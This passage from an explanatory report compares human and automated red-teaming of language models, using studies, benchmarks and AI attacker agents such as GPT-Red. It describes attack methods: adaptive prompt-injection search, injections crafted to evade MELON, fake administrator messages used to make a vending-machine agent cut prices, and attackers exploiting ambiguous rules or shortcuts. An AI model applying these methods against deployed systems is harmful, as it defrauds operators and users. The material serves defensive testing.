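The main weakness of the comparison is that people could use as many turns as they liked, and most of their successes took more than one. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, the best-known automated multi-turn attack, because its code wasn't available yet. Later programs did much better against circuit breakers. The automated Crescendo attack described earlier succeeded 54.2% of the time according to a judge model, close to the testers' 51.7%. Nasr and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model improves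 from a score for each attempt, and reached 100% on HarmBench requests. These tests used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that people won so clearly in 2024 largely because the six programs were weak.

According to Li and colleagues, human red-teaming also cost orders of magnitude more than the programs did. Successful attacks on RR took 13.9 minutes on average. If each failure used its full half hour, one pass through the 240 requests took about 87 hours, not counting any second or third attempts. In a separate test with 43 biology questions and no time limit, testers spent 240 hours and beat the six programs combined by 25.6 points. Li and colleagues say that their results are not "a declaration that human red teaming is superior".

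### Static attacks and an adaptive search

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks designed to adapt to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most.

For prompt injection, they ran the search program described earlier on 80 tasks from AgentDojo against four models, each without a defence and with seven different ones. They also tried the static attack that comes with AgentDojo. These are some of the 32 combinations, with ASRs over tasks:

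| Model | Defence | Static attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | PromptGuard | 35% | 99% | 22 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | None | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

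PIGuard and PromptGuard are classifiers for detecting prompt injections. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call, since the call must then have come from the retrieved text. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama trained to resist injections.

Across all 32 combinations, the static attack succeeded on 0–35% of tasks and the search on 47–100%. In 12 combinations the static attack never worked, but the search succeeded on 47–89% of tasks. Eight of those 12 involved GPT-5 Mini, on which the static attack failed with or without a defence. A developer using only that attack therefore couldn't have learned whether any of the seven defences helped GPT-5 Mini.

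Part of the gap comes from persistence, because the search could send up to 800 queries per task. But on tasks where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the combination. When the search attacked a classifier, it also received the classifier's confidence score, which shows how close a failed attempt came. The lamp shop's customers wouldn't get that score.

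Nasr and colleagues also raised the search's success rate against MELON on Llama from 76% to 95% by giving it a full description of how MELON worked. The search then wrote injections that were harmless if the agent seemed to be summarising a document, which is the task MELON gives the agent in its second run.

### Five hundred competitors

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors had to make an agent carry out a malicious task by writing text that it would encounter in a tool result. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. The shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200, so people kept improving attacks that already worked.

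The competition and the search shared 29 scenarios. At least one competitor succeeded on each of them, while the search succeeded on 20 (69%).

This result compares a group of people with a single run of the search, so it doesn't show that an individual tester is better. Hundreds of people may have tried a scenario, and the group succeeded if any one of them did. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse. A lead of two scenarios could easily be luck. Nasr and colleagues point out that the three may also have worked harder on some scenarios than on others.

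More runs might have closed the gap, unless the search could not solve the nine scenarios at all. Nasr and colleagues expect restarting the search to help considerably, because results varied greatly between runs. They also looked briefly through the search's attacks and noticed no completely new strategy, only known ones such as encodings, other languages and fake system messages. It is unclear whether the competitors were more original.

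It is hard to judge a defence by the share of a crowd's attack submissions that succeed. Nasr and colleagues compare this share with and without a defence for 30 pairs of model and defence. In 17 of the 30, the share was higher with the defence on. With Spotlighting, for example, it rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The defences are unlikely to have weakened the models that much. Each defended challenge used the same task as an undefended one, so people may have reused text that had already worked. MELON was the exception, lowering the share for five of the six models.

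Some rates appear as 0.0%, including those for GPT-5 on a travel task. Since the competitors beat every challenge, these are presumably rounded down from rates below one success in 2,000 submissions.

### Puzzle solvers who used scripts

Mulla, Pearce and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They analysed 400 days of attacks on Crucible, a free website with security puzzles, many of which require the user to make a language model reveal a secret string, known as a flag. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles. Users could type into a chat window or connect a script, and the website supplied example code for connecting one.

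In the study, users solved the puzzle in 47.6% of user-puzzle pairs where they attacked only by hand, and in 69.5% of those where they used any automation. Automation was rare, appearing in 347 pairs, or about 5% of the total.

Two of the study's examples show how the methods differ. In one puzzle, a chatbot had access to a film database with a hidden table of popcorn prices. A script repeatedly sent the chatbot database queries, varying them and its assurances that they were allowed. On the 614th attempt, the script misspelled the table's name, and the chatbot printed the prices while refusing the request. In another puzzle, a person working by hand presented the flag as the answer to a riddle and got it on the twelfth attempt. Few people would have sent 614 messages, but a script that only varied its wording might never have produced the riddle.

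Mulla and colleagues couldn't see who was using a script, so they inferred it from behaviour. They initially labelled a session as manual if it had ten or fewer requests, and as automated if it had more than 1,000 or came in rapid bursts. A trained classifier and two language models classified the less obvious sessions. One language model labelled 580 sessions as automated, while the other labelled 881.

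The "automated" label therefore partly reflects persistence. A visitor who sent three messages and left counts as a manual failure. There were probably many such visitors, since half of the users made 18 or fewer attempts in total and 41.1% never solved a puzzle. Users who connect a script are likely to be more committed, and perhaps more skilled. Because users chose their own method, the study can't separate the effect of the script from the effect of the person using it.

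Automation also let people make many more attempts. The paper reports an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The automated figure can't be right, because 868 sessions at that average would contain more attempts than the entire dataset. The paper's other figures imply an average of at most about 72, or nine times the manual average.

The 69.5% combines 160 purely automated cases, with a success rate of 76.9%, and 187 mixed cases in which the same person also worked partly by hand, with a rate of 63.1%. Including the mixed cases slightly lowers the rate for automation. Mulla and colleagues recommend a mixed approach, in which people find promising ideas and programs try variations. The success rates don't support this recommendation, but they don't count against it either, because people may turn to a script after failing by hand, and the mixed cases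 may therefore include more of the difficult puzzles.

The paper reports that manual solutions, when they worked, were faster by a factor of 5.2. We would expect a gap even if both methods were equally fast on any given puzzle, because people don't write scripts for puzzles they have already solved by hand.

The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and sells tools for automated red-teaming, so they have an interest in the result. But automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles, although on many of them only a few people used it.

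### Counting crowds and individuals

| | Li and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues | Mulla and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Up to three professionals per request | Over 500 competitors | Website users working by hand |
| Automation | Six attacks with one turn each | One run of an adaptive search | Users' own scripts, sometimes with manual work |
| ASR counted over | Requests | Scenarios | Pairs of user and puzzle |
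| ASR for people | 51.7–87.9% | 100% together, 75% for the best | 47.6% |
| ASR for automation | 8.3–68.3% | 69% | 69.5% |

Nasr and colleagues count all the competitors as one attacker to get 100%, while Mulla and colleagues count each user separately to get 47.6%. The results are much closer when Crucible's users are also counted together, since they solved 28 of the 30 puzzles by hand and 29 with at least some automation. The group working by hand was about 18 times as large, so comparing the two methods this way isn't fair either, but it shows that a crowd can solve nearly all the puzzles even when the average person fails about half the time.

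When testers are counted individually, the studies also agree more closely, but in favor of automation. Automation had the higher success rate on Crucible, and the automated search beat two of the three people who tried every AgentDojo scenario. A developer who employs three testers therefore shouldn't expect the results of a 500-person competition. Li and colleagues' small group of testers did well, but they were professionals and were compared with weaker automated attacks limited to one turn.

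The comparison also depends on the kind of goal. Crucible and AgentDojo check automatically whether an attack has succeeded, so an automated attack can stop once it succeeds. For HarmBench requests, somebody has to decide whether an answer is harmful and complete. At the lamp shop, a program can check the order records to see whether the assistant has issued a voucher above ten euros. Judging whether the assistant's advice on rewiring a lamp is dangerous would be harder for a program. A program can get the result wrong even when the goal looks easy to check, as when the ferry assistant gave part of its discount code in words.

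None of the studies gave people and programs the same budget. Li and colleagues limited people by time and programs by their standard settings. Nasr and colleagues limited the automated search to 800 queries but let people try as often as they wanted, and Crucible's users set their own limits. Equal time would favour programs, which can send thousands of messages in an hour, but equal money could favour either side, depending on who the people are. At the $200 an hour that Gray Swan has paid security professionals, the 87 hours people spent on RR would cost about $17,000. Nasr and colleagues attracted more than 500 people with $20,000 in prizes, which is about $40 per person, not counting the cost of building and running the competition.

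For goals that a program can check, the lamp shop would probably do best to run an adaptive search first and give its testers the goals that the search failed to achieve. In Nasr and colleagues' comparison, this would have left people with nine scenarios instead of 29. The testers could spend the rest of their time on goals that need human judgement.

### Safeguards on the models of 2026

The models in these studies are now old, and newer ones are much better protected against attacks written in advance. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran four families of automated attacks on two Claude models, using 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. Three judge models voted on every apparent success. Both Claude models resisted most of the attacks. Disguising the text in advance had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came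 from attacks that adapted over repeated tries. Testing Fable 5 only with disguises prepared in advance would therefore reveal very little about its remaining weaknesses.

Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Skilled red-teamers can still beat such classifiers, but it takes them a long time. The attacks described earlier that worked on all eight target questions took an average of 27 hours against an older Anthropic system and 100 hours against its replacement.

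By comparison, Li and colleagues' testers in 2024 averaged 13 to 17 minutes per success, depending on the defence. Eight successes at 17 minutes each would take less than two and a half hours. Anthropic's red-teamers had a harder task, because one attack had to work on all eight questions, so the times don't measure the improvement exactly.

It has also become harder to agree on whether people have jailbroken a model. Shortly after Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic denied that the result was a real jailbreak.

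Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June, three days after its release. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities immediately, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. After the report, Anthropic also found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

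The Amazon researchers beat the safeguards by the standard of the 2024 study, which counted a complete answer to a forbidden request as a success, but they achieved very little if success is measured by what an attacker gains. Anthropic doesn't say whether they worked by hand, so the case isn't clear evidence for human testing either.

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer an ambiguous request, or one that is probably harmless but that Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block as a safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one specific harmful thing, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful things. Anthropic classed all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 as minor and said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal one. It also reports that researchers from CAISI tested the safeguards and considered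 them extraordinarily strong.

Both statements come from the company that sells the model, and expert testers were still looking for weaknesses when it made them. But FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 also suggests that the model was unusually well protected. However, the classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

These safeguards mainly concern dangerous knowledge and cyberattacks, so they don't show how well an agent resists prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in an email or review. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for such attacks. This is encouraging for a developer who builds on the model, but a benchmark can't test for an application's own weaknesses, such as the lamp shop's habit of trusting delivery notes.

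Anthropic has replaced Fable 5 twice since June. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November version, which again has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A jailbreak that failed in June may work on the new version, or the reverse, so a developer who switches to it needs to repeat both the automated attacks and the best human ones.

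## AI agents that do the tester's work

Developers replace their models every few months, and repeating weeks of human testing each time is expensive. Several companies have therefore built AI attackers that copy a human tester's routine. The attacker is a language model connected to the target and given a goal and some tactics. It exchanges several messages with the target and records failed attempts so that it can try something else.

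### From supplied strategies to a plain request

In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) used models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as attackers. The researchers work at Scale AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that their attackers succeed.

Each attacker works in cycles. It receives a forbidden request and a strategy, and writes a plan that the target never sees. It then talks to the target, usually for three or six messages. A judge model gives a verdict with a reason, and the attacker writes down what to change. Failed cycles stay in the attacker's context, so the next plan can build on them. After ten failures with one strategy, the attacker's record of failures is cleared and it starts on the next strategy.

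The routine began with a person giving the attacker feedback between attempts. The team then turned the most useful feedback into fixed prompts. Experienced red-teamers also wrote eight strategies, which an attacker received only after its own approaches had failed.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet got GPT-4o to comply with 97.5% of 200 HarmBench requests, about the same success rate as expert human testers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a harder target: the best attacking model, o3, succeeded on 60.5% of the requests, fewer than the best of the other methods in the comparison.

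The human strategies helped most against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that expertise matters more when the target is well defended. But an attacker that received the strategies also got up to 80 more cycles per request, which may account for some of the gain. The extra cycles probably don't explain all of it, because going beyond ten cycles with the same strategy brought little benefit.

A later experiment at OpenAI, reported in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), separated the effect of reading the target's replies from the effect of making more attempts. A model attacked a GPT-5-series target either with independent attempts or by revising each attempt after seeing the result of the last, with the same number of queries each way. Revising succeeded on more of the goals, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

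Dreadnode's agent, from May 2026, leaves more of the choices to the AI. It can choose from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways to transform a prompt (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*). The tester describes the goal in plain language, and the agent picks the attacks, writes and runs a script, and sorts the results by severity. The tester can then ask for something different, such as an attack over several turns, without explaining the goal again.

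They tried it on Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, with 68 goals. The agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours, and the tester wrote no code. The paper reports an ASR of 85%, which matches 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks, but it lists only 401 full jailbreaks and 20 partial ones. The other 152 findings must be responses that the system classified as refusals. If only full jailbreaks count, the ASR is 59.5%. That figure also depends on a single judge, Kimi K2, which wrote the attacks too. Kritz and colleagues had found that attackers claimed too many successes when they judged themselves, and used a separate model to check the final results.

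Dheekonda and colleagues claim a reduction "from weeks to hours" in the paper's subtitle, but nobody timed human testers on the same task. They also acknowledge that they didn't compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. All three work for Dreadnode, which sells the platform.

### Puzzles, a competition and a vending machine

An older test from Dreadnode does allow some comparison with people. In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 70 security puzzles from Crucible. The models had to write code to attack each target, and most had ten runs per puzzle, with up to 100 steps in each. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 puzzles (61%) at least once. It succeeded in 46.9% of its runs overall and 62% of those on ordinary prompt injection puzzles.

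Dawson and colleagues report that models were sometimes more than 5,000 times as fast as people. But the average human time for one puzzle was 2,440 hours, or over three months, which presumably included time people spent asleep or at work. The puzzles each side solved are more informative. Only 4 of 69 people solved a puzzle called "turtle", but three of the models did. None of the models solved "extractor2", which 99 of 444 people had solved. These models are long out of date, so their failures don't show what agents can't do now.

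GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a much stronger attacker. OpenAI trained it from GPT-5.5 by having it attack a group of models that were learning to resist its attacks. GPT-Red writes an attack into a file, sends it to the target, reads what the target did and then edits the file. In one test, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing the possible numbers into groups and working out which group contained the PIN.

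OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people wrote indirect prompt injections. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but it had trained against OpenAI's own models, often with access to token probabilities that an outside tester wouldn't see.

The 13% figure is also ambiguous. OpenAI's announcement describes it as a share of scenarios, while Wallace and colleagues refer to an average attack success rate. If it is the average for individual human attacks, the competitors as a group may have broken far more than 13% of the scenarios. It would also be less surprising that GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human figure with a single attack that it couldn't test first. GPT-Red's lead over the human figure is still large, and it would probably beat most individual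 testers at this task.

GPT-Red has also attacked a live application, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. The researchers gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a close simulation to practise on, and three goals. On the real machine, GPT-Red added false details to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The test shows that an agent can do this work, but not that it does it better than human testers, because nobody asked them to try the same goals.

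### What 11 practitioners kept for themselves

People can also steer an automated attacker without choosing its attacks. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses personas, or short descriptions of people, for this. GPT-4o rewrites a harmful request as the person described might ask it. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, first tested the method without human help on six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared it with RainbowPlus, an existing method that varies the type of harm and the style of attack.

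| Personas added to RainbowPlus | ASR over attempts | Diversity score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| One historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| One yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Red-teaming experts, generated during the run | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Ordinary users, generated during the run | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The diversity score is higher when the prompts share fewer words. The revisionist persona worked well because it moved requests into the past, but its prompts resembled each other. Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona's motives make attacks more successful, while details of everyday life make them more varied. Their explanation is tentative because they tried only four fixed personas, and GPT-4o both wrote the attacks and judged them.

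They then asked 11 people who test generative AI at work to try it. The participants spent ten minutes rewriting prompts by hand, ten minutes using RainbowTeaming's categories, and half an hour using personas they wrote themselves. Ten of them based at least one persona on themselves, typically with a few hobbies. Some held back because making a harmful request as "I" felt uncomfortable. One said that writing in the third person "made it feel more like an experiment".

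The participants let the AI turn their personas into attacks and suggest ideas when they got stuck, but they described the personas and decided what to do with the results themselves. All of them edited the AI's prompts, and editing made up a third of their recorded actions, more than any other activity. They often used a suggestion as a starting point for a different idea. When the AI proposed emphasising a persona's technical skill, for example, one participant instead made the persona a researcher in a hurry.

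Participants who edited more had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Deng and colleagues take this as a reason to spend more time on editing, but every edit is also another try, and writing personas leaves less time for edits. With 11 participants, one error could change the result. The paper reports no successes for the participant who wrote the most personas, but elsewhere describes a successful jailbreak by the same person.

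The participants didn't think the tool should replace human testers. One noticed that most of its prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group. Others wanted to add real incidents their companies had collected. But two said it would be a cheap alternative when no human testers were available.

### How much of the job agents now cover

Agents can now try known tactics, read the replies and revise their attempts at any hour, work that used to take up much of a tester's session. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) argue in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that manual testing is also inconsistent and misses some routes of attack. GPT-Red is the best evidence that agents can take over this part of the job. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Dylan Hunn, one of its creators, calling it "very, very good at finding exactly what will work".

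*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) is weaker evidence because it compares an adaptive attacker only with fixed, hand-written templates, which a human tester would have revised.

The argument for people starts with what they had already done before these attackers began.

| Attacker | What people supplied | What the AI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale's attackers | 200 requests, eight strategies and the routine | Wrote and revised conversations |
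| Dreadnode's agent | 68 goals and a catalogue of attacks | Chose, ran and scored attacks |
| GPT-Red | A goal, a place for the attack and rules on what it could change | Searched for text that worked |
| AIRTBench models | A puzzle with a checkable answer | Wrote and ran code |

Choosing a goal takes knowledge of the setting. An agent could easily have found the returns clerk's way to redirect a lamp using only an order number and a postcode. But it might not have known that the lamp shop prints both on the parcel label, which makes the weakness serious. The shop could include this in the agent's instructions, but somebody would first have to realise that it matters.

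People may also notice harms that nobody listed. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red isn't always better than human red-teamers, who may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it doesn't consider. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. None of these studies counts the unlisted harms that people noticed and agents missed, or gives people and agents the same application and budget. This advantage may not last, because an agent could also propose goals after reading a product's documentation.

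There is better evidence that people need to decide which results matter. In one of OpenAI's training exercises, the target was told never to output emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic check counted the characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous rules like this. A human reviewer would probably reject the result and rewrite the rule.

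Developers also need attackers that they haven't used for training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. But on several sets of indirect attacks and scenarios that the researchers had held out of training, GPT-5.6's resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Some of the failures are grading errors, and the two kinds of attack aren't directly comparable. Still, a low failure rate against GPT-Red doesn't show how the model would do against a person with a different approach. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, similarly recommends competitions because real attackers keep adapting to their targets. OpenAI also continues to use human and outside testers.

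### Dividing the work

In the simplest arrangement, people write the goals and rules, an agent attacks, and people review what it finds. The lamp shop could run an agent every night and after every change to the system prompt, but reviewing the findings could take much longer than the attacks. At two minutes per finding, a person would need about 19 hours to review the 573 findings from Dreadnode's three-hour run. The shop could have people read every serious finding and a sample of the rest, though they might miss a problem in the findings they don't read.

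The shop already has a test copy for the agent to attack, but it would also need code that enforces the rules, because written instructions alone may not be enough. An agent with access to the shop's test database might change the delivery address there, which a real attacker couldn't do. Agents tend to look for such shortcuts, so during GPT-Red's training, automatic checks rejected attacks that changed anything a real attacker couldn't reach.

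An agent that runs overnight and finds nothing may simply have been broken. In July 2026, Dreadnode (2026) added a record of which tools and other components were faulty during a run, so testers can check for this afterwards.

Alternatively, a person could find a weakness and an agent could explore it. Once the security tester has found that the assistant obeys instructions in delivery notes, an agent could try the same trick overnight in fifty wordings and six languages. Agents are well suited to such repetitive work, but the results may all be versions of one idea. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against a single model settled on a narrow range of attacks. Someone would still have to work out which successful attacks need separate fixes.

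In a third arrangement, studied by Deng and colleagues, the AI drafts prompts and a person edits them. This suits goals that depend on how customers talk, and a clerk with no knowledge of jailbreaks could take part. But it is slow, and the 11 practitioners in the study each made only 15 to 21 recorded actions in about 50 minutes. It also exposes people to as much disturbing material as manual testing does. Writing the prompts in the third person may make the material easier to bear, but they may then sound less like real users.

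The lamp shop can combine these arrangements. With twelve sessions, it might use two to write goals and set up the agent, four to review the agent's findings, and six for testers to explore on their own. At least two of the exploratory sessions should come before anyone sees the agent's results, so that the testers don't just follow its ideas. This split leaves half as many sessions for manual attacks as before, which is a loss if the agent is weak. The shop can't use GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps for internal use, so it should first try its own agent on a few weaknesses that the testers have already confirmed.
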